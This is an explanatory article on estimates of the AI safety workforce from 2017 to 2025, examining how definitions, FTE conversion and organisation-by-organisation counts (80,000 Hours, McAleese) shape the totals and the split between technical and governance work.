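# How Many People Work on AI Safety, and on What: Headcount Estimates by Subfield

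## What the estimates count and why people make them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through faults in the systems or through the ways people build and use them. Since about 2018, researchers, career advisers and journalists have tried to estimate how many people do this full time. The best-known figures are about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. One person produced both figures by listing organisations and estimating the staff at each, and both depend heavily on what that person counted as AI safety.

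The estimate of 1,100 people and two others could all be right, because they cover different populations. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, says in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that 1,100 is probably an undercount, because it covers only organisations that openly describe their work as AI safety. The charity's own estimate is that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at staffing in the AI companies and estimated that the group might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or a few hundred people.

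### Full-time equivalents, fields and agendas

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one full-time person, or of several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount. *Employed in R&D in FTE*, from the United Nations' trade and development body, UNCTAD, gives the official definition for research staff as the hours spent on research and development in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period. Two people who each spend half their working week on safety count as one FTE but as two people in a headcount. Eurostat (2026), the EU's statistical office, publishes research staff numbers in both units, using surveys and administrative registers. AI safety has no comparable statistics. Someone making an estimate typically reads an organisation's staff page, guesses what share of the people there work on safety, and writes down a round number,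 so the FTE figures are usually imprecise.

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems themselves safe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists the main kinds, including interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions), evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do), and methods for monitoring or confining a system that might misbehave. AI governance is work on the policies, laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. It covers auditing standards, liability law, control over access to computing power, and international agreements. Some estimates group governance with advocacy and forecasting under the wider label "non-technical".

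An agenda is a smaller unit, a line of research with a shared method and account of how it would reduce risk. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge which is more truthful, even if the human doesn't fully understand the subject. Agendas can overlap. Someone who uses interpretability tools to improve an evaluation belongs to two, so the counter has to divide that person between them or pick one. The boundary between technical and non-technical work is also unclear. 80,000 Hours lists research on scenarios of AI progress as technical, while other counters would call it forecasting and count it as non-technical.

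The estimates also depend on what counts as "safety". The 2022 total covered only work meant to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. It left out the safety of self-driving cars and research on biased algorithms, which many people would call AI safety.

### One group of ten, counted seven ways

An example shows how much these choices change the count. Suppose a research group has ten people. Four are full-time technical researchers working on existential risk. Two more do the same research half time and spend the other half on ordinary machine learning. The other four, all full time, are a PhD student writing a thesis on interpretability, an engineer who builds filters to stop a chatbot producing abusive content, a policy analyst, and an office manager. Each row of the table applies the rules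 from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Rule added | Effect | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Count every name on the staff page | Everybody is in | 10 |
| Convert to FTEs | The two part-timers become one | 9 |
| Leave out support staff | The office manager drops out | 8 |
| Existential risk only | The filter engineer drops out | 7 |
| Technical work only | The policy analyst drops out | 6 |
| Paid staff only | The PhD student drops out | 5 |
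| Full-time staff only | The part-timers drop out | 4 |

Each of these rules is defensible, and official statisticians have had to decide the same cases. Ireland's Central Statistics Office's *Headcount of All Research Personnel by sector of performance and year* includes PhD researchers among research staff. Eurostat's definition of "R&D personnel" includes managers, administrators and clerical workers who directly serve a research project, but not canteen or security staff, so the office manager would probably count. Eurostat also has a much broader category, people with a degree or a job in science and technology, which is comparable to counting everyone who has ever finished an AI safety training course. It notes that this category gives significantly higher numbers.

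The total can also fall to zero if the group calls itself a centre for trustworthy machine learning, because someone searching for AI safety organisations may never find it.

The spread matters most when people compare estimates from different years. If one person counts by the strictest rule in 2022 and another counts by the loosest in 2025, this group could hire nobody and still appear to grow from four to ten.

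### The argument from neglectedness

Most of the counts exist because of a single argument about where an extra worker does the most good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out this argument, multiplying three factors to estimate the good done by one additional person. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness is the proportion by which one extra person increases the effort, which is 1/N in a field of N people, so calculating it requires a headcount.

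Returns are likely to diminish because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* supports this by citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by four economists that documents falling returns to research in crop yields, medicine and computer chips. The paper estimates that doubling the density of a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

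Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea a mathematical form. For research on a problem of unknown difficulty, the expected benefit B should often grow with roughly the logarithm of the resources R:

B = k log R + c

where k and c are constants. The intuition is that if a solution might as easily take ten person-years as a hundred or a thousand, each doubling of effort buys about the same chance of reaching it. The slope of the curve is k/R, so a field with ten times the resources gives an extra worker a tenth of the effect. On this model, somebody who joined a field of 400 added 2.75 times as much as somebody who joins the same field at 1,100.

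For a problem that needs solving only once, R should be all the effort in the field's history, as 80,000 Hours points out in a footnote. A headcount measures only this year's effort, which stays proportional to the total while the field grows at a steady percentage rate, but not when growth speeds up or stalls.

A rough count is enough for comparing AI safety with other problems. 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness on a logarithmic scale that drops two points for each tenfold increase in full-time staff, so 100 people score 8, 1,000 score 6 and 10,000 score 4. The difference between 400 and 1,100 people is about 0.9 of a point. 80,000 Hours considers the comparison between two problems a close call if their total scores differ by three points or less, so a 0.9-point error would rarely decide between AI safety and, say, global health. It could easily decide between two agendas within AI safety,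 where the numbers are smaller and the other factors more alike.

The argument also rests on assumptions that we can't check by counting people, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges most of them. Returns may increase while a field is very small, which its footnote suggests means fewer than 100 people. Several safety agendas are that small, and a newcomer to one may benefit from colleagues who can review work, share tools and train others. Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if other people avoid it for bad reasons. Few scientists work on the underlying causes of ageing, partly because many think the problem is very hard, which is also a reason for a newcomer to hesitate.

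Indirect effort is harder to account for in AI safety. Much of the progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers working on something else. Similarly, an engineer who makes a commercial model follow instructions more reliably may be contributing to safety without appearing in any count. 80,000 Hours counts only deliberate effort, then lowers the solvability score where there is a lot of indirect work. This is consistent, but it moves the uncertainty into solvability, which 80,000 Hours describes as typically the hardest factor to score.

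How the problem is defined can also bias the result. A narrowly defined problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, and dividing the scale of all harm from AI by the number of people at self-described safety organisations uses two different definitions of the problem in one calculation. Headcounts also treat workers as interchangeable, although 80,000 Hours itself thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median one.

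80,000 Hours applies the argument to AI by comparing its few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 of the World Health Organisation. It concludes that each additional person working on AI risk can make a bigger difference. The comparison is inconsistent, since the employee totals include all staff, even office managers, while the AI figure is for people focused on particular risks. AI safety is still small by comparison, because each of those organisations is only one among many in its area, so the true gap is almost certainly wider than the figures suggest.

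### Accidents, misuse, structure and many agents

People also use headcounts to ask whether the field is spread sensibly across different kinds of risk, which requires a way to classify the risks. Analysts used to sort them into accidents and misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these two categories left out a large part of the risks.

An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses AI unethically, such as by faking a voice for a phishing attack. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, competition and institutions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one country track another's missile submarines, the second country has reason to fear losing its ability to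 strike back, which gives it a motive to escalate early in a crisis. This makes nuclear war more likely even though no system has malfunctioned and nobody has misused one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is to imagine changing the behaviour of one person or one system. If the danger would stay about the same, its cause is structural. Real cases can have both kinds of cause. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They worried that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Anyone who counts research on such crashes only under "accidents" will miss the structural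 causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more social scientists and historians to study those causes, but a list of machine-learning labs will mostly leave these researchers out.

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions among several AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into miscoordination, where systems with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where systems with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where systems cooperate although people want them to compete. Rival shops' pricing programs would be colluding if they settled on high prices. Multi-agent risk only partly overlaps with structural risk. The nuclear example is a structural risk that doesn't require AI systems to interact, while two delivery robots that block each other in a corridor are a multi-agent problem that changes nobody's incentives.

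Researchers on this side of the field raised the suspicion that safety research has concentrated on a single powerful system. Hammond and colleagues write that most of the work deals with the robustness, interpretability or alignment of one system, where alignment means that the system pursues the goals its users or developers intend. They object that aligning every system with its own user would not prevent conflict if the users' interests clash. Errors that are tolerable in one system can also compound across a network of systems.

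The report also gives reasons for the imbalance. Groups of advanced AI systems were still rare when it was written, and researchers had not solved even the simpler single-system problem. A reader who accepts these reasons might agree that the imbalance exists but not that anything is wrong with it. The report comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to promote this kind of research, and it assesses the literature without counting people. Anyone who tried to count them would have to decide how to classify work on several single-system safety methods, such as debate, that use more than one AI system.

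### Kinds of evidence

The earliest figures are informed guesses by people who knew the field well enough to name most of its members, along with directories that list individuals. Organisational counts add up separate guesses for each employer. Agenda surveys estimate how many people pursue each line of research. They give the most direct evidence of how people in the field divide their attention, but are also the most prone to double counting. The big AI companies seldom publish the size of their safety teams, so estimates for them rely on employees' profiles on professional networking sites. Publication counts tally papers and their authors, which includes academics who belong to no safety organisation but misses people whose work never appears in a journal or at a conference.

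## Informed guesses and directories of people, 2018 to 2022

The first estimates came from people who knew the field well enough to count it entirely or mostly from memory. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave figures for 2017 and 2022 in a Twitter thread, and the news site Vox gave one for 2020. Two posts from 2022 gave one estimate each, one on the discussion site LessWrong and the other on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members started many of the early AI safety organisations. The investors Hogarth and Benaich (2021) did some research of their own for *State of AI Report*, their yearly slide deck on the AI industry.

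| Year | Estimate | Who made it | People covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 30 | Todd | AI safety researchers |
| 2020 | About 50 | Vox | Full-time technical workers worldwide |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Hogarth and Benaich | Alignment researchers at seven organisations |
| 2022 | About 100 | Todd | Researchers in about ten groups |
| 2022 | 100 to 200 | Effective altruism forum post | Full-time technical researchers |
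| 2022 | About 150 | LessWrong post | Full-time technical workers |

The list has no figures for 2018 or 2019. If Todd and Vox meant the same kind of worker, growth at a steady rate from Todd's 30 to Vox's 50 would mean about 36 people in 2018 and 42 in 2019. None of the six figures separates out governance.

Todd reached 100 by multiplying about 10 groups by about 10 researchers each. He was replying to people who thought AI safety had become saturated, and he compared the 100 with more than 100,000 researchers working on AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. That thousand-to-one ratio depends on a broad definition of capabilities researchers. Counting only people who advance the state of the art would give a number far below 100,000, though almost certainly still above 100. Todd later said his figure was off the top of his head and missed a year of growth. He raised it to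 300 technical researchers, and warned that 300 was more likely to be too high than too low. Some of that increase was real growth, but it mostly shows how rough the first estimate was.

Hogarth and Benaich counted researchers working on long-term alignment at seven industry and university labs, and left out safety work on nearer-term problems. DeepMind had the largest team, and Anthropic had the highest share of its staff on alignment, at 42%. Their summary slide gives a second figure of fewer than 50 people working full time on safety at the major AI labs. The two figures are probably compatible because the first count included university groups, but people quoting the report could cite either 50 or 100.

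Some guesses relied on others. In an online discussion in mid-2022, someone repeated the range of 100 to 200 but admitted that they had only heard it and had no great reference for it. They cited the slide on the seven organisations as support, reasoning that independent researchers, smaller groups and several months of growth could raise its count of fewer than 100 into that range. That is possible, but the slide is also consistent with many other totals.

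One estimate from 2021 is much higher than the others. It put the number of "highly engaged" effective altruists at about 2,000, of whom 450 worked on AI safety. That is more than four times Hogarth and Benaich's upper limit for the seven leading organisations. The most likely explanation is a broader definition of "working on AI safety" that includes governance, support staff and perhaps students.

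### AI Watch, a directory of positions

A directory should be more reliable than memory, because other people can check the names. *AI Watch* is Issa Rice's attempt to build one for everyone connected with AI safety. Each record in the database is a position, which links one person to one organisation and has fields for a start date, an end date and a subject. The June 2024 version holds 9,061 positions.

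Rice describes an entry in the directory as mostly a sociological sign that a position or organisation is associated with the AI safety communities and claims to work on the problem. The person listed may not work on safety full time, or at all, so the total is not a headcount. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, appears under ten organisations, Elon Musk under three, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, under two. The directory lists 363 people under OpenAI alone, although Hogarth and Benaich had found fewer than 50 full-time safety researchers at all the major labs together in 2021. Some of the 363 arrived later and some had already left, but most must have worked on something other than safety.

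The dates are too incomplete to solve the problem. About two-thirds of the positions, 6,172, have no end date, which can mean that the person is still there or that nobody recorded the departure. Subtracting departures from starts, using the recorded dates up to the end of 2022, leaves about 4,700 positions open. Rice doesn't publish this figure, which is more than ten times as large as any 2022 estimate of the field. The starts are also an unreliable measure of growth. They drop from 931 in 2021 to 717 in 2022 and 534 in 2023, when the field was growing by other accounts, so the people entering the data had probably fallen behind.

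The directory can also leave out people and organisations. Rice explains that the site's funder pays mainly for updating entries for organisations already listed and adding some new ones connected with effective altruism. In 2022, a reader couldn't find Conjecture or Apart Research, two alignment groups that started that year, or several well-known independent researchers in the directory.

AI Watch is close to useless for a split by subfield, and Rice warns readers that the table will be useful only in the future. Of the 9,061 positions, 8,928 (98.5%) have no subject. The remaining 133 include 49 in technical research, one in policy and one in strategy. The 133 are just the positions that somebody got round to labelling, not a random sample, so the 96% technical share among those 51 can't be applied to the whole field. A separate database field, for how each position relates to AI safety,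 is blank in 8,149 cases.

A table also lists 15 research agendas and the people associated with each. Christopher Olah is the only person listed under interpretability, and Christiano the only one under debate. Four agendas, including preference learning, have no one listed. The table is a reasonable guide to who was prominent in a line of research at some point, but it can't be used to work out how many people worked on one.

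### The 80,000 Hours estimate of 300

The best-known early figure came from this database. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of the problem, Benjamin Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. About two-thirds, or roughly 200, did technical research, and the other 100 or so did strategy and policy research or advocacy. The latter number is about the earliest figure for the non-technical side.

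Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from around 100 people to around 1,500. The footnote on method explains that deciding whether a research agenda was specifically about AI safety required judgment. It adds that the total could be too low if AI Watch lacked data on some organisations, and too high if it counted people twice or kept people who had left the field. 80,000 Hours later disclosed that the whole exercise took three or four hours. Because the database had so few subject labels, the two-thirds share presumably rests on Hilton's own reading of what each organisation did.

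Readers were surprised that a decade of effort had produced only 300 people, and one asked why. Hilton replied that the definition was strict. It excluded people still training for the field, as well as Hilton, who had just spent a long time writing about AI risk. It was unclear whether to include a safety organisation's operations staff, but Hilton thought such ambiguities mattered much less than the errors in the data.

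Hilton also argued that 300 was plausible given the size of effective altruism, which had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people focused on existential risk or the long-term future. The reasoning was that hardly anybody outside the movement worked on AI safety, so the field had to be a fraction of those people. This is a weak check because AI Watch follows the same communities, so both the database and the check would miss any researchers working on existential risk elsewhere, such as at a Chinese university.

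The interval from 100 to 1,500 people spans a factor of 15, but the field was tiny even at the upper end, which is less than a fifth of the staff of the World Health Organisation. The two ends are only about 2.4 points apart on the charity's neglectedness scale, so the uncertainty about the headcount couldn't by itself settle a comparison with another cause.

The interval is much less useful for finer breakdowns. Applying Hilton's shares to both ends gives roughly 70 to 1,000 technical workers, which includes every 2022 estimate in the table above and Todd's revised 300. That hardly confirms those estimates, since the range would also have fit a field that had doubled or shrunk since 2021. The non-technical range is about 33 to 500 people, and even that treats the one-third share as exact, although Hilton gave no interval for it.

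### The revision to 400

80,000 Hours raised its estimate to around 400 people on 19 December 2022, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. It put three-quarters of the 400 in technical work. Hilton again made the estimate, this time spending about two days and using three methods.

For the first estimate, Hilton went through the organisations in AI Watch and estimated the full-time equivalents at each from the numbers of staff and researchers listed there. For the second, Hilton adapted an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which also tries to count academics by estimating what proportion of university computer science is relevant. Hilton added a similar allowance for other subjects. The third used Stephen McAleese's 2022 count of organisations with slightly different categories.

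| Method | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76 to 536) | 151 (51 to 359) | 56% |
| Adapted from Leech | 580 (125 to 1,848) | 100 (48 to 268) | 85% |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110 to 552) | 81 (36 to 193) | 77% |

The last column is calculated from Hilton's figures. Hilton combined the three methods by taking the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three numbers), which gives less weight to a single high value than an ordinary average does. The result is about 312 technical and 107 governance workers, or 419 in total, of whom 74% are technical. This matches the published estimate of 400 people, three-quarters of them technical.

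The two methods give similar totals but very different splits between technical and governance work. The AI Watch method gives 1.3 technical workers for each person in governance, while the method adapted from Leech gives nearly six. Much of the difference comes from academia, because an allowance for relevant computer science adds mostly technical people. Whether three-quarters of the field was technical in 2022 therefore depends on how many university researchers belonged to it, which is hard to determine from staff pages.

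The new interval is also much narrower than the old one, spanning a factor of 5 instead of 15. Averaging would explain some of the narrowing. Hilton assumed that each estimate was roughly lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), which suits quantities that people tend to get wrong by a multiple. Under that assumption, the geometric mean of the three technical estimates would have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about 3.4 if their errors were independent, and about 8 if they shared all their errors. The published interval for the whole field is roughly midway between the two.

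The errors probably overlapped. All three methods mainly cover organisations known to the same community. One person made the judgement calls in all three, and adjusted McAleese's categories to match the other two. If Hilton defined "directly working on existential risk" too broadly or too narrowly, all three estimates would be off in the same direction. Hilton recognised this kind of uncertainty and said that more work would do little to reduce it.

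A commenter on the new estimate objected to that line itself, arguing that many researchers do work technically indistinguishable from research on existential risk without describing it that way. The commenter added that telling them they don't count could put off people who were growing more concerned anyway. I think this is a stronger objection to the count than to the conclusion that the field is neglected. Counting those researchers could multiply the total, but many of them would be doing what 80,000 Hours calls indirect work, which it accounts for under solvability.

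Hilton separately estimated the number of people in complementary roles, such as support staff, using the ratio of all staff to researchers at the organisations where AI Watch had enough data. The mean was 770, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 800, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. That interval seems too wide for the estimate to be useful, and 80,000 Hours described the estimate as highly uncertain.

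80,000 Hours described the rise from 300 to 400 as an improved estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. Hilton didn't think the difference would change anyone's decision, since the field was highly neglected either way.

### How the 300 spread

By then others were repeating the first figure, Hilton's 300. State of AI (2022), the next edition of the slide deck, reported an estimated 300 researchers working full time on AI safety and cited the 80,000 Hours profile. Hilton's estimate had included people in advocacy, so "researchers" was already slightly wrong. State of AI's *2022 report launch* (2022), the web page introducing that edition, then placed the 300 at large AI labs and compared them with fewer than 100 in the previous year's report.

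Those two numbers measure different things. The earlier one came from Hogarth and Benaich's own research on alignment at seven organisations, some of them academic. The later one was a worldwide estimate that also included nonprofits and governance. A reader of the launch page would reasonably have concluded that the big companies had tripled their safety staff in a year, but neither source had measured that.

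Todd's revised figure of 300 is a less clear case. It covered only technical researchers, while Hilton's 300 included about 200 of them, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. They also share some evidence, because the footnote behind Todd's figure drew on several sources, including AI Watch. Todd's original 100 and Hogarth and Benaich's "fewer than 100" are a better pair, because one came from memory, the other came from research, and neither seems to have relied on the other. Both concentrated on established groups, though, so they could easily have missed the same independent researchers and students.

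In July 2025, 80,000 Hours published a new profile on power-seeking AI by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi, which Qureshi described as a replacement for the 2022 article. 80,000 Hours now gives the original estimate of 300 for 2022 and doesn't mention the revised estimate of 400. With a 2025 count of 1,100, the field appears 3.7 times as large as in 2022 by the original estimate, but 2.75 times as large by the revised one.

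The charity's current estimate of "a few thousand" is about ten times the 300, but the difference may not all be growth. The newer figure covers people working on major AI risks in general, and 80,000 Hours notes that not all of them focus on power-seeking AI. It gives no interval or method for the estimate. Hilton's interval for 2022 already went up to 1,500.

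## Counts made organisation by organisation: technical work and governance

The 2022 figure of 400 and the 2025 figure of 1,100 both come from Stephen McAleese's lists of organisations. For 2022, McAleese counted 277 people in technical research and 86 in non-technical work, and rounded these to 300 and 100. The 2025 count was about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work.

Counting this way lets readers check each row, and many did. Their corrections mostly suggest that the 2025 total is too low, possibly by half or more. The split between technical work and governance is less reliable than the total, because it depends on which kinds of organisation are included.

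### How the 2022 count worked

Within work on existential risk, McAleese's technical category covered machine-learning experiments and conceptual research. The non-technical category covered governance, policy and studies of the field itself, such as headcounts.

McAleese drew staff numbers from four kinds of source, from most to least reliable: web pages on which an organisation names its researchers, answers from people who worked there, author lists on safety publications, and LinkedIn's estimate of an organisation's staff. For DeepMind, McAleese counted the different names on papers the company had tagged as safety research. Counting authors can overstate the number of safety researchers, because someone who helped with one paper counts as much as the person who led it. It can also understate the number, because it misses safety researchers who published nothing.

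Each row of the resulting table has a central estimate, low and high figures meant to contain the true value with 95% probability, and a confidence rating.

| Row | Central | Low | High | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, a nonprofit | 12 | 10 | 20 | High |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 25 | 5 | 50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5 | 60 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5 | 40 | Low |
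| Other technical researchers | 80 | 15 | 150 | Medium |
| All 22 technical rows | 277 | 99 | 558 | |
| All 13 non-technical rows | 86 | 41 | 203 | |

The rows that McAleese rated "high" add up to only 86 of the 277 technical researchers. Most of these rows are for small groups with a good staff page.

The largest row, with 29% of the technical total, counts people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish their work, but worked for none of the listed organisations. It originally included everyone who had posted there, but a reader objected that most of the leading authors were already counted under an employer. McAleese then looked up each person who had posted within a period of about six months and kept the roughly 80 without a listed employer. They included independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and PhD students.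 One post in six months is weak evidence of full-time work, so these people could easily amount to far fewer than 80 full-time equivalents.

The non-technical table has a similar row based on Google Scholar, where researchers label their own profiles. About 45 profiles had the label "AI governance", and about eight of those people worked at none of the listed organisations. McAleese entered 10 in this row.

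Readers' comments changed the non-technical table more than the technical one. A draft counted 93 people, and one reader argued that about 55 was closer. McAleese deleted two institutes, listed at 10 and 5 people, because they had no full-time non-technical researchers. McAleese also reduced the count for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, from 10 to 4, and added eight people at the think tank Rethink Priorities.

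McAleese and the reader didn't settle how many people to count at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a national-security think tank in Washington. The reader had heard on good authority that it had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept the figure at 10 because CSET had published more than 20 pieces that year and about half seemed to concern AI governance. Both could be right, since a researcher can write about AI governance without trying to prevent a catastrophe. The published total of 86 is more than 50% higher than the reader's 55.

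### Why the published range is too wide

McAleese added up the low figures and the high figures separately to get a range of 140 to 761 people for the whole field, around a central total of 363. This range is too wide if the errors in different rows are independent.

Each row's true value has about a 2.5% chance of being below its low figure, so the chance that this happens in two independent rows is about 1 in 1,600. For the technical total to be as low as 99, the estimates would have to be far too high in nearly all 22 rows. It is much more likely that some are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

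The usual way to combine independent errors is to square the distance from the centre to the bound in each row, add the squares and take the root:

total error = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

where e₁ is the distance in the first row, and so on. Applied to McAleese's tables, separately for the high and the low figures, this gives ranges less than half as wide.

| | Central | Bounds added up | Independent errors |
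|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 277 | 99 to 558 | 203 to 374 |
| Non-technical | 86 | 41 to 203 | 70 to 128 |
| Whole field | 363 | 140 to 761 | 288 to 469 |

The last column is only approximate. Most rows' ranges extend further above the central figure than below it, so the best estimate of the total should be somewhat higher than 363. The 80 "others" account for more than half of the squared error on the high side and over three-quarters on the low side, so better information about that group would have narrowed the technical range more than better information about all the companies.

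The errors were not fully independent, though. One person applied one definition throughout, and if McAleese defined "existential risk" too broadly, many rows would be too high together. Adding the bounds would be correct if every row shared the same error, so a realistic range for the listed groups lies between the two columns. Neither column accounts for organisations McAleese didn't know about. McAleese thought some were probably missing, which makes it reasonable to round 363 up to 400.

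### The 2025 count

McAleese repeated the exercise in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), with much longer lists of organisations. McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, Google's web research tool, to help identify them, then checked their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn and recent research and made an "intuitive guess" of each one's headcount. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, also supplied data on organisations.

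The first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 full-time equivalents, 620 of them at organisations still active in 2025. It also listed 45 non-technical organisations with 489 full-time equivalents. McAleese rounded the technical count to 600 and the non-technical count to 500.

The 2025 tables give no ranges or confidence ratings, but many of the non-technical headcounts appear to be rounded. Of the 45 entries in that table, 29 are multiples of five, compared with about nine expected by chance, and those 29 account for 380 of the 489 people. If the 2025 total were proportionally as uncertain as the published 2022 total, it could range from about 420 to 2,300.

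The definition was also broader than in 2022, when only work on existential risk counted. A reader asked whether the count covered only the risk of misaligned AI or other catastrophic risks too, and McAleese answered that the technical organisations worked on a range of risks, including misuse. The technical table includes several AI security companies, such as Lakera. The non-technical table includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which have 15 people each and mostly study the effects of AI on society. Most of their work would probably not have counted under the 2022 rule.

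"Governance" is a loose name for the non-technical half, since only 223 of the 489 people are at organisations McAleese labels as governance. Another 161 are at research organisations, and 79 are at advocacy organisations such as Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. The other 26 are at organisations that do forecasting, support whistleblowers or monitor the AI companies. Because the labels apply to whole organisations, they don't show how many individuals do each job. Someone who had worked in US AI governance for three years tried to count individuals, using staff pages and LinkedIn, and found about three researchers for every advocate. McAleese's tables have about two people at research organisations for every one at an advocacy organisation, and the ratio would be higher if it included researchers at governance institutes.

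### Mistakes in the 2025 tables

The technical rows in the first version add up to 649 people, not 645. Three of the 70 organisations had closed, which leaves 67 active organisations and 624 people. McAleese gave 68 and 620, but all these differences are too small to matter.

A larger mistake was that Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons and research programmes, appeared twice, with 10 people and with 40. When a reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced both with a single row of 30. The corrected rows add up to 629, or 604 at active organisations, and the revised text has those figures. The last line of the revised table still has the old total of 645, so people can accurately cite 604, 620, 629 or 645 from the same work.

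The revised text also gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 people, but the table below it still lists 45 and 489. McAleese had promised readers that he would add some missing organisations, and presumably added four to the underlying spreadsheet but not to the printed table.

OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute are in both tables and clearly have both technical and non-technical staff. Epoch AI is also in both, with 5 technical and 20 non-technical staff, so its staff may not be double counted either. But both tables label its work as forecasting, and neither explains why 5 forecasters are technical and 20 are not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, is listed as closed in 2024 in the technical table and as started in 2024 in the non-technical table. It moved from research to advocacy rather than closing.

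The table lists 40 technical staff and no governance staff at Anthropic, but 10 governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind. A reader could see a case for including all the leading companies or none of them, and McAleese agreed to add more. Giving Anthropic 10 governance staff as well would raise the non-technical total by only 2%. The companies' technical figures are a bigger problem. The count has 90 technical staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, well below the few hundred safety staff Olson estimated for the AI companies.

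### Growth and longer lists

The total of the printed tables rose from 363 in 2022 to 1,093 in 2025, after correcting the figure for Apart Research. Some of the increase comes from new staff and some from organisations McAleese hadn't counted before. Matching the two sets of tables row by row gives a rough split between these sources.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 total | 277 | 86 |
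| Net change at organisations in the 2022 table | +26 | +90 |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but were not in that table | +143 | +128 |
| Organisations that started in 2023 or later | +238 | +195 |
| "Other" researchers, with no equivalent row in 2025 | −80 | −10 |
| 2025 total | 604 | 489 |

New organisations account for more than half of the additions. The largest are the UK AI Security Institute, with 75 people across the two tables, and the European AI Office, with 50. These are new jobs, although some of the people in them must have come from older groups.

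The third row of the table includes the Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018, with 20 people in the 2025 table, and The Future Society, a think tank founded in 2014, with 18. Five of the 128 non-technical people are at the Center for AI Safety, which McAleese listed as a technical group in 2022. That leaves about 120 of the 489 at organisations that existed in 2022 but that McAleese didn't count then. A similar adjustment for Epoch AI leaves 138 on the technical side.

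Together these organisations have about 260 people, equal to roughly 70% of the 2022 total. The 2022 count probably missed fewer than that, because most of these organisations must have been smaller then and some of their members were already among the 80 "others". Still, the field was larger in 2022 than McAleese thought, so dividing 1,100 by 400 exaggerates how fast it grew.

The total for organisations already in the 2022 technical table rose only from 197 people to 223. Anthropic gained 25 and Apart Research 26, so the rest must have shrunk by 25 between them. Some of that decline is real, since MIRI ended its technical research and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed, but some comes from how the headcounts were estimated. CHAI's count fell from 25 to 10, the largest drop at any organisation still running, and one of its own members disputes the 10.

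### How scope moves the split

The technical share of the people McAleese counted fell from 76% in 2022 to 55% in 2025. Several choices about scope affect these percentages, so they don't by themselves show that governance had nearly caught up.

| What to include | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 as published | 277 | 86 | 76% |
| 2022 without the "other" rows | 197 | 76 | 72% |
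| 2025, with Apart Research corrected | 604 | 489 | 55% |
| 2025, plus 80 "other" technical researchers | 684 | 489 | 58% |
| 2025, only organisations also in the 2022 table | 223 | 166 | 57% |
| 2025, with a narrower view of governance | 604 | 398 | 60% |

The narrower count in the last row excludes the European AI Office, much of whose work is ordinary administration of EU law. It includes only a quarter of the staff at three institutes with broad remits: Ada Lovelace, AI Now and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A member of the Leverhulme Centre suggested that fraction for the Centre and expected a similar one at Ada Lovelace. Applying it to AI Now is a guess.

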